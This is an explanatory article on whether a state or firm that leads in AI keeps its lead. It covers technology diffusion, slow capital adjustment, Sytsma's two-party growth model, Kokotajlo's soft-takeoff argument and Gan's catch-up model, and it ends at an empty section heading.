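# Technology Diffusion and Slow Capital Adjustment as Limits on an Early Lead in AI

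## Early leads and the forces said to shrink them

Technology diffusion is the spread of know-how from those who have it to those who do not. Capital adjustment is building new plants, equipment and infrastructure, or putting existing ones to new uses. Both are ordinary parts of economic growth. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), some people also cite them as reasons to expect that whoever gets to a powerful technology first will not stay far ahead for long. They argue that rivals learn what the pioneer knows, and that the pioneer cannot quickly build everything it would need to make full use of its lead.

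The debate is about whether the first state or firm to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain lasting dominance or only a head start. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study by the economist Tobias Sytsma for the research organization RAND, examines the question using a formal model with two parties. The leader is the state, bloc or firm that is ahead in AI, and the follower is the one trying to catch up.

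### From better AI to higher income

A lead in AI can be in capability, deployment, hardware, or income. Capability is what the best systems can do, and deployment is how much an economy uses them productively. Hardware (chips, data centers, power) limits how much AI anyone can run, whatever the demand. Income depends on the other three.

Suppose one of two bakeries in a town works out a recipe for dough that rises in half the time. The quality of the recipe corresponds to capability, and the number of loaves the bakery makes with it each day corresponds to deployment. If the dough needs special warming cabinets, these correspond to hardware, and their number limits how much of the new bread the bakery can make, however good the recipe. The bakery also needs ordinary things such as ovens, vans and shop space before it can sell much more than it did. The revenue can then pay for more cabinets,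 and daily practice may improve the recipe, so deployment can feed back into hardware and capability. Meanwhile, the other bakery can buy a loaf and experiment, or hire away one of the first bakery's assistants.

Sytsma's equation for this chain starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how capital and labor combine into output:

Y = K^α (X L)^(1−α)

Y is a bloc's total output. K is its general capital, which includes all productive assets not specific to AI. L is effective labor, the combined work of people and AI systems. X is the level of technology, or how much each unit of that labor accomplishes. The exponent α (alpha) is capital's share of output. Sytsma sets it at 0.3 because the share has stayed around 0.30 to 0.35 in developed economies for decades.

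Effective labor is a plain sum, L = H + ηA. Here H is human labor, A is AI labor, and η (eta) is the productivity of a unit of AI labor relative to a unit of human labor. Sytsma tries values of η from 1 to 16. The upper figure has a homely origin: a system that runs day and night puts in about 4.2 times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, and it might also be up to four times as efficient. Dividing everything by H gives output per person:

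y = k^α [X(1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

In this version, y is output per person, k is general capital per person, and a is AI labor per person, which measures deployment. In an economy without AI, a = 0 and the bracket reduces to X.

Adding human and AI labor together is a strong assumption. It means that AI can take over any task a person does, which is one meaning of "AGI" but describes most workplaces poorly so far. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix. Extra deployment then adds less to effective labor as long as people remain important to production, but income still depends on capital, technology and deployment.

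Hardware acts through a, so it does not appear separately in the formula. If a bloc wants to run more AI than its data centers can carry, its hardware determines its output. General capital and AI hardware are therefore separate quantities, and a claim about slow capital may be true of only one of them.

### Log gaps and half-lives

To compare the two parties Sytsma uses log gaps. A log gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. It is 0 at parity, 0.5 when the leader is about 65 percent ahead, 0.69 when the leader has twice as much, 1 at a ratio of about 2.7, and 4.6 at a hundredfold ratio. Logarithms are convenient here because they turn multiplication into addition. Taking them on both sides of the equation for y gives

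ln y = α ln k + (1−α)[ln X + ln(1 + ηa)]

and subtracting the follower's version from the leader's gives the income gap:

Δy = αΔκ + (1−α)(Δx + Δz)

Δ (delta) marks a log gap between leader and follower. Δy is the gap in income per person, Δκ (kappa) the gap in general capital per person, Δx the gap in technology, and Δz the gap in deployment, measured by the term 1 + ηa. The income gap is a weighted sum of the other three. With α at 0.3, the weights are 0.3 for capital and 0.7 each for technology and deployment.

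Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good as the follower's, so that Δx is 0.69, and the leader runs one unit of AI labor per person while the follower runs half a unit, with η equal to 1. Effective labor per person is then 2 for the leader and 1.5 for the follower, so Δz is 0.29. If both have the same general capital per person, the income gap is 0.7 × 0.98, or 0.69, and the leader is about twice as rich. If the leader's capital per person then grows until it is also ahead by 0.98, the income gap rises to 0.98, a ratio of nearly 2.7. The dispute over capital adjustment is about this rise from 2 to 2.7 and how long it takes.

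Deploying more AI adds little to effective labor while AI does only a small share of the work. If AI does a hundredth as much work as people, doubling the amount of AI labor raises effective labor by about 1 percent. If AI does ten times as much work as people, the same doubling raises it by about 91 percent. A follower that is slow to adopt AI may therefore hardly notice the loss at first.

Gaps also change over time, and the simplest way for them to shrink is at a constant proportional rate. Sytsma's illustration is a technology gap that decays at a rate of 0.14 a year. If nothing else affects the gap, it halves every ln 2 / 0.14 years, or about every five years. The gap here is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's. A leader whose technology starts out four times as good has a log gap of 1.39. After five years the gap is 0.69 and the leader's technology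 is twice as good; after ten years it is 1.4 times as good, and after fifteen about 1.2 times. Most of the visible catching up comes early, and a small, shrinking lead remains. If the gap instead grows at a constant proportional rate, the same arithmetic gives its doubling time.

### Diffusion and capital friction

Diffusion raises the follower's technology towards the leader's. Know-how reaches the follower through publication, imitation, hiring, purchase or theft. How much the follower gains depends on its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand, adapt and use that know-how.

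Capital adjustment friction is anything that makes capital slow or costly to build or to move to a new use, such as scarce finance, cautious management or long construction times. Better technology raises the leader's income at once, but this friction delays the further gain that comes from building more capital, and the follower may catch up in the meantime.

RAND's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) lists technology diffusion and slow capital adjustment together as forces that can dampen an early lead. In the paper's model, however, diffusion can reverse a widening gap, while slow adjustment of general capital changes only the gap's timing.

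### Three kinds of advantage

The oldest term in use for an early lead, "first-mover advantage", comes from business scholars. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* (2010) defines it as the benefit a firm gains from entering a new market early. Lieberman holds that the advantage will not last unless the market has at least one of four features: technology that the pioneer can keep to itself, scarce resources that it can seize before others, costs to customers of switching supplier, or network effects, which make a product more attractive the more people use it. Montgomery and Lieberman's *First Movers Advantages* (1988) also describes drawbacks to being early, since latecomers free-ride on the pioneer's investments and enter once much of the uncertainty has gone. A new generation of technology can also give latecomers a way in, while the established firm may find it hard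 to change.

Sytsma uses the term a little differently, to mean the head start itself, a temporary initial lead in AI capability, deployment or infrastructure. In the model, this lead lasts between three months and two years and then fades. In both uses, the benefit is temporary unless something else sustains it.

Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that keeps widening through feedback between capability, deployment and investment, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in any relevant time. It differs from a first-mover advantage in whether the lead grows or shrinks, so the initial size of a lead is little help in telling them apart. For example, suppose two leaders each start 20 percent ahead, but the first leader's log gap halves every five years while the second's doubles. After twenty years, the first is about 1 percent ahead, and the second is at more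 than eighteen times its follower's level.

Sytsma cautions that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent, because its direction can change with conditions, and that it does not mean the leader can force anyone to do anything.

That last point distinguishes it from a decisive strategic advantage, a phrase popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom meant a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A party has either reached this threshold or not. The threshold also depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference article, notes that a technology capable of dominating the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A party with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to secure the economic kind, but the economic kind can also arise without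 it, from a modest lead and enough feedback. In Sytsma's account, whether great wealth then becomes political or military control depends on institutions, deterrence and choice, which the equations do not include.

### Two expectations

Sytsma sets the model between two views of what AGI will do to competition.

On one view, AGI is transformative but will spread as earlier technologies did. Rivals will invest, imitate and shift resources, and the only real uncertainty is how long they will take. Sytsma's shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the historical cases behind this view, which are Britain's monopoly in machinery, which eroded despite efforts to protect it, and America's dominance in semiconductors. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it looked to many people like the next case, because R1 appeared to match leading American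 models at a fraction of the cost and under American export controls.

Research on firms gives this view some support. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1993 study in which Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed. Researchers had overlooked these failures and counted successful followers as pioneers. A later study of European mobile telephony found that early firms lost their advantages in market share and profit when third-generation networks replaced second-generation ones. Neither finding concerns states or a technology that might help improve itself.

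Some writers on AI also doubt that a small lead would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if progress is continuous, a very advanced system might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over someone with today's AI but none over a rival who is only slightly behind. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition between the United States and China as a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to a finish line. It argues that the spread of AI matters more than the date of its invention.

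Those who hold the other view accept the history but doubt that it will repeat itself, because AI can help make better AI, which would let a lead reinforce itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a cautious version of this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in early 2025. He wrote that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies would at least temporarily be alone in having the most powerful systems, and their lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is more confident, arguing that policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In its account, more computing power allows more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and increasingly capable models take over part of the research on their successors.

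In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) set out the skeptics' case in order to dispute it. He argued from historical analogies that a decisive lead could emerge even if AI improved gradually. Sytsma adds that a lead might compound without self-improving AI if wide use generates experience that improves the models, or if income from AI pays for hardware that the follower cannot match.

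The two sides sometimes mean different gaps. Anthropic ranks model capability first among the competitive fronts, but accepts that China could overcome a deficit there by deploying nearly equal systems faster and more widely. Sytsma makes the converse point about DeepSeek. A cheaper training method can let a follower catch up in capability while still lagging in deployment, and it doesn't give the follower more data centers.

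## How to measure a lead and tell whether it is closing

Even people who agree to compare capability can disagree about whether a lead is shrinking, because they may measure it differently. The capability gap is the difference between what the leader's and the follower's AI systems can do at a given moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving.

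In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored just under 145, a gap of about 7 points. OpenAI's o3 model had passed DeepSeek's score in April, so the calendar lag was about eight months. Neither the gap nor the lag measures the catch-up time, which depends on how fast DeepSeek could have improved without new American models to learn from.

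### A lead in ideas and a lead in years

A well-known argument failed because it rested on a confusion between two of these measures. In his 2019 essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo granted the skeptics' premise that AI would develop like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors and no sudden jump. He thought a 30-year lead would have been enough for a decisive strategic advantage in the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910 on the chess Elo scale, which corresponds to a 90 percent chance of winning. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage. Leads of about a year are normal in technology, so he put the chance that a single project would gain such an advantage at 30 percent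 or more.

Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, which Kokotajlo explained by saying that discoveries leak out of whole economies. A single company can keep its discoveries to itself for a few years while investors fund it. It can also use everything that others publish, so it always has more ideas to work with than any one rival, and its private stock grows. Even good spying takes time to produce results. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

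In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew his 2019 argument about decisive strategic advantage (DSA), in which he had confused a lead measured in private ideas with a lead measured in years. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If research speeds up tenfold and the follower gains 1,000 a year, it is 0.3 years behind, although the leader still has the same 300 private ideas. Kokotajlo had assumed that the speed-up would cut the lead needed for dominance from 30 years to three, but that a project three years ahead before the speed-up could stay three years ahead. Measured in ideas, the lead needed is 3,000 both before the speed-up (30 years at 100 ideas a year) and after it (three years at 1,000 a year), and the leader has only 300.

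He compared the competitors to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one starting three seconds after the other. If both accelerate at 3 meters per second squared, they are 22.5 meters apart when the first car has been moving for four seconds and 76.5 meters apart after ten. The distance more than triples while the delay stays at three seconds. The log gap falls from 2.8 to 0.7, because the first car has gone sixteen times as far as the second at four seconds but only about twice as far at ten. The analogy describes the case in which every project keeps all its ideas secret and relies on its own research.

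Real projects also draw on public research. Kokotajlo therefore imagined a leader that finds 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and takes 90 percent from public discoveries. Suppose that after the speed-up both projects get 900 public ideas a year, and the leader adds 100 of its own while the follower adds 80. After a year, the leader's advantage has grown from 300 ideas to 320. But the follower now gains 980 ideas a year, so it could cover that distance in about four months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

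He kept part of his position. He still believed that the time needed for dominance shrinks as progress accelerates, and that a company starting with 30 percent of the relevant research would probably have enough to become dominant.

A commenter on the review argued that spying, theft and defection are largely social processes and may not speed up as much as research does, so a leader could accumulate more secrets before they leak. The arithmetic partly supports this. If a secret keeps for two years on average, a leader that finds 100 ideas a year in-house holds about 200 at any time, and one that finds 1,000 a year holds about 2,000. At either pace, the leader is two years ahead if it has no other source of ideas, and about two and a half months ahead if in-house work supplies only a tenth of its new ideas. At 30 percent, the lead is about seven months, which by Kokotajlo's reckoning would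 be enough if progress ran 100 times faster than in the industrial era, but too little if it ran 10 times faster. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on how long secrets keep and how much of the research the leader does itself. Kokotajlo agreed that leaks would speed up less than research, but wasn't sure the effect was large enough to offset the automatic shrinkage of the lead.

Another commenter asked whether the power to dominate always depends on the lead in ideas, with the lead in years mattering only through its effect on that lead. "Maybe", Kokotajlo answered. He called his own model "a bit janky" because it made power depend on years and then adjusted the number of years for the pace of progress. He thought the simpler view would gain support if historical data showed that the years needed for dominance fell proportionally as the yearly output of ideas rose. The choice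 between these views affects what to measure. The capability gap is the right measure if a better weapon wins because of how much better it is, but the leader needs time if it must build and use the weapon before the follower has one.

### Catching a leader that stops

For the two cars, the calendar lag equals the time the second needs to reach the first one's present position, because each has its own engine. A follower that learns from the leader is different, because a leader that stops advancing also stops producing things to copy.

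The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works this out in a study of whether rival powers could agree to pause AI development. Capability is an index that runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With F for the leader's capability and F_B for the follower's, the follower's speed is

dF_B/dt = a_B e^(γ_B t) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ max(F − F_B, 0)

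The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at a_B, grows at the rate γ_B (gamma) as computing power accumulates, and rises with φ (phi), which measures how much research benefits from better AI models. The part after the plus sign is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the capability gap each month and stops if the follower draws ahead. The 1966 Nelson–Phelps model in economics also ties diffusion to the size of the gap.

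Gan derives a formula for the catch-up time from a simpler version in which the follower's own research has a constant speed a. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap then shrinks at the speed a + δG. Own research takes off a fixed amount each month, while diffusion takes off a fixed share of whatever is left. The gap reaches zero after

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

Suppose the leader advances one step a month and the follower, six steps behind, keeps pace. The follower gets 0.2 steps a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. The calendar lag is six months. Diffusion closes 0.8/6 of the gap each month, so δ is 0.133, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months. The follower covers the first three steps in just under four months but needs more than eight for the other three, because there is less left to copy and it must rely more on its own slow research. If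 its own research produced the full step each month, without diffusion, it would catch up in six months.

Gan took the calibration's 12-month catch-up time and six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). That forecasting group judged that China was about four to eight months behind the United States but would need roughly a year to catch up if American development stopped. The group reasoned that much of China's progress came from American algorithms and from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. From the lag and catch-up time, Gan calculated the share of the follower's progress that diffusion would have to supply. In the simple version of the model, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94 percent if the lag is four months, 80 percent if it is six and 58 percent if it is eight. In the full version, where research accelerates,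 the share for a six-month lag is 81 percent at the start. Nobody has measured that share directly, and Gan presents the numbers as an illustration.

A leader may also slow down without stopping. If it advances at a constant speed ν (nu), the gap approaches (ν − a)/δ. In the six-step example, if the leader slows from one step a month to half a step, its lead shrinks from 6 steps to 2.25 and stays there. The follower never overtakes, but its catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 7. If the leader slows to 0.1 steps a month, which is less than the follower manages by itself, the follower passes it after about 16 months. If the leader instead doubles its speed, the gap grows to 13.5 steps, but the calendar lag rises only from 6 months to 6.75.

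So a leader stays ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the full calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed when the two have equal capability. Because research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, the leader can stay ahead by using only about 0.86 percent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

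The three measures diverge completely if both sides pause. In Gan's calibration, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The calendar lags in the table follow from the definition.

| Months into the pause | Capability gap (index points) | Calendar lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 6 | 12.0 |
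| 12 | 0.058 | 18 | 8.6 |
| 24 | 0.058 | 30 | 5.7 |

While the leader and the follower are both paused, the gap between them stays fixed. The lag, which is the time since the leader passed the follower's current level, grows by a month every month. But the time the follower would need to catch up falls by half over two years, because a follower that secretly restarted then would have far more computing power for its research. An observer who tracked only the lag would wrongly conclude that the lead was becoming more secure.

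Followers with the same lag can take different amounts of time to catch up. Among those six months behind, the calibrated follower, which depends mostly on diffusion, needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. One that keeps pace entirely through its own research needs 6 months, and one with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4. A follower that catches the leader may still not finish first. If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the follower gets ahead, but the leader reaches the top of the index first, in month 39.6.

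### Four meanings of convergence

A follower can gain on the leader for years without being on course to catch up. Much of the confusion over this comes from the word "convergence", which economists studying national incomes have used for several outcomes. In a survey of that research, *Econometric aspects of convergence*, Smith (2024) concludes that the usual tests "are measuring different things".

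Parity, the outcome most people have in mind, means that the log gap falls to 0 and each country's starting point no longer matters. Economists call this absolute or unconditional convergence.

Often the follower levels off at a constant fraction of the leader's level instead of reaching parity. Smith cites a model of China's growth by Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao in which Chinese productivity catches up at a rate of 8 percent but levels off at 46.7 percent of the American figure, leaving a persistent log gap of 0.76. Economists call this conditional convergence, because each country moves towards a level set by its own circumstances, such as how much it invests. In the early years it can look the same as full catch-up.

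Equal growth rates are an even weaker outcome. Suppose the leader's growth exceeds the follower's by 10 percentage points divided by the number of the year, so by 10 points in the first year, 5 in the second and 3.3 in the third. The two growth rates converge, but the log gap has widened by about 0.52 after a century and keeps widening without limit.

Convergence may also happen only within a group of similar economies, which economists call club convergence. Rich countries draw closer to one another while poor ones remain in a poverty trap, and the gap between the groups persists. A study of only the rich countries would find convergence and miss that gap.

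Researchers have two standard tests. Beta-convergence means that economies which start out poorer grow faster. Sigma-convergence means that the spread of incomes across economies gets smaller. The tests can disagree, as in these two invented sets of three economies over 20 years, where the spread is the standard deviation of log income:

| | Incomes at the start | Incomes 20 years later | Spread |
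|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 100, 200, 400 | 250, 400, 640 | 0.57, then 0.38 |
| Set B | 100, 110, 120 | 260, 230, 200 | 0.07, then 0.11 |

In both sets the poorest economy grows fastest and the richest slowest, so both pass the beta test. Only set A passes the sigma test, because in set B the poorest economy overtakes the others and opens a larger gap than the one it closed.

Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*, give the general rule. If β is the yearly rate at which gaps close and random shocks hit each economy independently, then

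(spread this year)² = e^(−2β) × (spread last year)² + (size of shocks)²

The spread shrinks as poorer economies catch up and widens again when new shocks hit. Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimate a β of about 0.02 a year for the American states, which is close to the rate in set A and gives a half-life of about 35 years. If yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.03, the spread would settle at about 0.15. With the same β, a spread that began at 0.4 would shrink toward that level, while one that began at 0.1 would grow toward it. *Sigma Convergence Versus Beta Convergence* reports a similar pattern among American counties, which show beta convergence even though the spread among them has not fallen, either nationally or within most states.

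With only a leader and a follower, the spread is half the size of the log gap, so the two tests agree unless the follower overtakes. Neither test shows why a gap is closing. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, poorer economies catch up because additional capital is worth more where capital is scarce, and they would do so even if no know-how crossed a border.

The answer also depends on which economies researchers include and when they start counting. Smith recounts that William Baumol found convergence among industrial countries between 1870 and 1979, and that Bradford DeLong objected that the sample consisted of countries that had ended up rich. It left out Argentina, which was rich in the nineteenth century but fell behind. DeLong also criticized the quality of the 1870 figures. Underestimating a country's starting income overstates its later growth, so errors of this kind make countries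 appear to converge more than they did. Worldwide, studies that count from 1960 find no absolute convergence, while more recent work finds some since 2000.

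## How diffusion narrows a gap, and when it fails to

A follower can improve its technology by making its own discoveries or by learning what the leader already knows. Only the latter is diffusion, and it slows once the leader stops producing anything new to copy, as in Gan's example of a halted leader.

Learning how a technology works is also different from using it widely. Economists often call both diffusion, but the spread of use is deployment, and it can fail even after the machines have arrived. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, give the example of early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa. Farmers could import them, but the tractors often stood idle or lost money because their makers had designed them for other kinds of farm and because credit, fuel and repair shops were scarce.

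### The advantage of backwardness

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1962 that being behind has an advantage. A backward country can borrow techniques that others took decades to work out, and the further behind it is, the more there is to borrow. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, gave this idea its standard mathematical form, although their own subject was education. They had noticed that better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner. These farmers could judge from the farm journals which ideas were promising, while a less educated farmer was prudent to wait and see how the neighbors got on. (They admitted that some of the correlation might be spurious, since progressive and prosperous families also gave their children more schooling.)

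In their model T is the best technology available and A is the technology in use. Later economists applied the model to countries by letting T stand for the leader's level and A for the follower's. The follower's growth rate is then

growth of A = φ(T − A)/A

Here φ (phi) is a constant that measures how fast the follower learns, and it rises with education. (In Gan's model, φ is instead the research function.) A follower grows at the rate φ when it is at half the leader's level, 3φ at a quarter, and only φ/9 at nine-tenths.

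Suppose the leader's technology grows at a steady rate g. A follower that is far behind grows faster than g and gains on the leader. As it gains, it has less left to learn and its growth slows, until the two grow at the same rate. At that point

φ(T − A)/A = g, so T/A = 1 + g/φ, and A/T = φ/(φ + g)

The follower reaches parity only if g is zero. Otherwise, diffusion alone leaves a persistent gap, which is larger the faster the leader advances and smaller the faster the follower learns. The follower's distance from its final ratio shrinks at the rate φ + g. With φ at 4 percent and g at 2 percent, a follower that starts at 20 percent of the leader's level reaches 43 percent after about 12 years and 55 percent after 23, approaching a final ratio of 67 percent.

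The table compares that follower with two others. The calendar lag is ln(T/A)/g, where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column shows how long it would take to close half of the gap T − A if the leader stopped advancing.

| Leader's growth, g | Learning rate, φ | Follower's final level, as a share of the leader's | Calendar lag | Time to close half the gap if the leader stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
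| 2% | 4% | 67% | 20 years | 17 years |
| 20% | 4% | 17% | 9 years | 17 years |
| 20% | 40% | 67% | 2 years | 1.7 years |

If the leader makes discoveries ten times as fast and the follower's learning rate stays the same, the follower drops from two-thirds of the leader's level to a sixth, and the log gap rises from 0.41 to 1.79, even though the calendar lag falls by more than half. If the learning rate also rises tenfold, the follower returns to two-thirds of the leader's level and is only two years behind. So when research speeds up generally, the relative gap stays the same only if diffusion speeds up in the same proportion.

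Diffusion might speed up somewhat, because more discoveries mean more publications to read and more products to take apart. But training engineers and reorganizing factories may take about as long as before. Nelson and Phelps also considered a simpler model in which the follower always runs a fixed number of years behind. With a delay of 20 years, the follower would be at 67 percent of the leader's level if the leader grows at 2 percent a year, but at less than 2 percent if the leader grows at 20 percent. They thought this model unrealistic because people should adopt techniques faster when there is a larger backlog of profitable ones. Their main equation includes that effect, so the fall to a sixth already allows for the extra growth a follower gets from having more to copy.

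### Adding the follower's own research

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, add independent discovery to the equation. If the leader's technology grows at rate g, the follower's own research would raise its technology at rate gᵢ, and c is the learning rate, the ratio of the follower's technology to the leader's settles at c/(c + g − gᵢ). With c at 4 percent and the leader growing at 2 percent, a follower whose own research contributes 1 percent settles at 80 percent of the leader's level, compared with 67 percent for one that does no research. A follower reaches parity only if its own research contributes as much growth as the leader's.

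A follower with a limited number of skilled people has to divide them between research and imitation. In a simple version of the model, the return to imitation depends on how much is left to copy, while the return to research does not. If the same people could add 2 percent a year through research, or 4 percent multiplied by the proportional gap (T − A)/A through imitation, where T is the leader's level and A is the follower's, then imitation adds more until the follower reaches two-thirds of the leader's level, and research adds more after that. A country can therefore grow quickly for decades by copying without having tested whether it can do the research needed to catch up fully.

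### When the follower falls behind without limit

The Nelson–Phelps equation can greatly overstate how fast a follower that is far behind will grow. For a follower at 1 percent of the leader's level with a learning rate of 4 percent, it predicts growth of nearly 400 percent a year. In practice, countries that far behind often cannot use the leader's technology at all, because they lack the skills, equipment and suppliers it requires.

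Benhabib and Spiegel compare the equation with a second one, the logistic form, in which the follower's growth rate is

growth of A = gᵢ + c(1 − A/T)

The term in brackets can never exceed 1, so diffusion adds at most c to the follower's growth, however far behind it is. The ratio of the follower's level to the leader's settles where both grow at the same rate, at 1 − (g − gᵢ)/c. This is positive only if c is larger than g − gᵢ, the leader's growth minus the follower's growth from its own research. If c is smaller, the follower grows more slowly than the leader however wide the gap is, and its relative level falls toward zero.

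The next table takes a follower that does no research of its own and has a learning rate of 4 percent under both equations.

| Leader's growth | Final ratio, Nelson–Phelps form | Final ratio, logistic form |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 50% |
| 3% | 57% | 25% |
| 5% | 44% | falls toward 0 |
| 20% | 17% | falls toward 0 |

The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's eventually doubles about every 69 years if the leader grows at 5 percent, and about every four years if the leader grows at 20 percent. A follower whose own research contributes 2 percent to its growth could keep up with a leader growing at less than 6 percent. The two equations give similar results for a follower that is close behind, so its experience in ordinary times is a poor guide to which would hold if the leader sped up.

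Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two forms on total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantities of capital and labor, in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. The logistic form fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling per adult in 1960 to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries with less, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. This is limited evidence for the threshold, because they estimated it from the same 35 years of data, and they do not present the result as a formal test. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, but schooling had spread so widely that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

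### What a follower needs in order to learn

The learning rate in these equations measures absorptive capacity, a term the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularized around 1990. They argued that how much a firm can learn from outside depends largely on what it already knows. A firm's own research therefore produces discoveries and also maintains its ability to understand other people's. If this is right, the equations are too simple in treating research and diffusion as separate amounts to add together, because a follower that gave up research to rely on imitation would also reduce its learning rate.

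A country's absorptive capacity includes much more than research. Imam and Temple point out that an engineer is more useful where firms can finance new equipment, managers can reorganize the work and the electricity is reliable. Because each of these raises the value of the others, supplying only one may achieve little. Some technologies depend less on such complements than others. Mobile phones spread quickly among fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala, who needed little else to benefit from them. The fishermen used the phones to compare prices in different markets before deciding where to land their catch.

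In Parello and Venturini's *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth* (2025), whether a follower country learns from the leader depends on physical capital. A firm in the follower country must pay a one-off cost to adapt the leader's technology. This cost rises in proportion to the ratio of the leader's capital per worker to the follower's, while the benefit rises less than proportionally. If the ratio is very high, adaptation costs more than it is worth and the follower learns nothing from the leader. Adaptation is also not worth the cost when the ratio is very close to 1, because too little is left to learn, and in their calibration the follower stops about 5 percent short of the leader.

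They then tested for such a threshold in data on 157 countries between 1950 and 2019. Having less capital per person than the United States went with faster growth only in countries that had at least about a quarter of the American level. More precisely, the threshold was an American level about 4.3 times the country's own, with a plausible range of 3.4 to 5.8. Federico and Parello (2025), in *Productive Public Spending, Knowledge Spillovers and Convergence*, used a different statistical method on 110 countries and put the threshold at a fifth of the American level. The two estimates are close, but the studies share an author and a theory and draw on much of the same history.

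China's growth is hard to reconcile with a threshold of this size. Parello and Venturini put American capital per worker in 1978 at about 67 times China's, and they set the costs in their calibration so that a country with that little capital could still learn. By their statistical estimate, though, China had far too little capital to benefit, yet it became the best-known example of catching up. The threshold may also reflect something other than learning. In the standard neoclassical growth model, capital-poor countries grow faster without any transfer of knowledge, because extra capital is worth more where capital is scarce. The estimates are better evidence that very poor countries often fail to catch up than that a lack of capital stops them from learning.

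### What imitation costs

Firms pay to innovate instead of waiting for a leader's know-how to reach them partly because copying is expensive. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study, published in 1981, in which he and his colleagues measured the cost of imitation. They collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. The costs covered everything from applied research to building the plant and starting to sell.

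On average, legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. If a product took five years to develop and a rival began work on the day it went on sale, the rival's version would appear about three and a half years later. But costs varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had spent. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as innovating, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Often this was because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products, which its patents did not disclose and rivals could not easily get.

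Patents did little to stop imitation. Rivals copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11 percent, and by about 30 percent for prescription drugs. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to publish what it was keeping secret.

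Rivals learn about a new product much sooner than they can copy it. Mansfield (1985) surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. Most of the delay in imitation thus comes afterward, while the imitator works out how to make and sell its own version. Mansfield's imitators were also large firms in the same industries and country as the innovators, so they were better placed than most followers to use what they learned. A firm or country with less experience should expect imitation to cost more and take longer.

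### Arrival and use over two centuries

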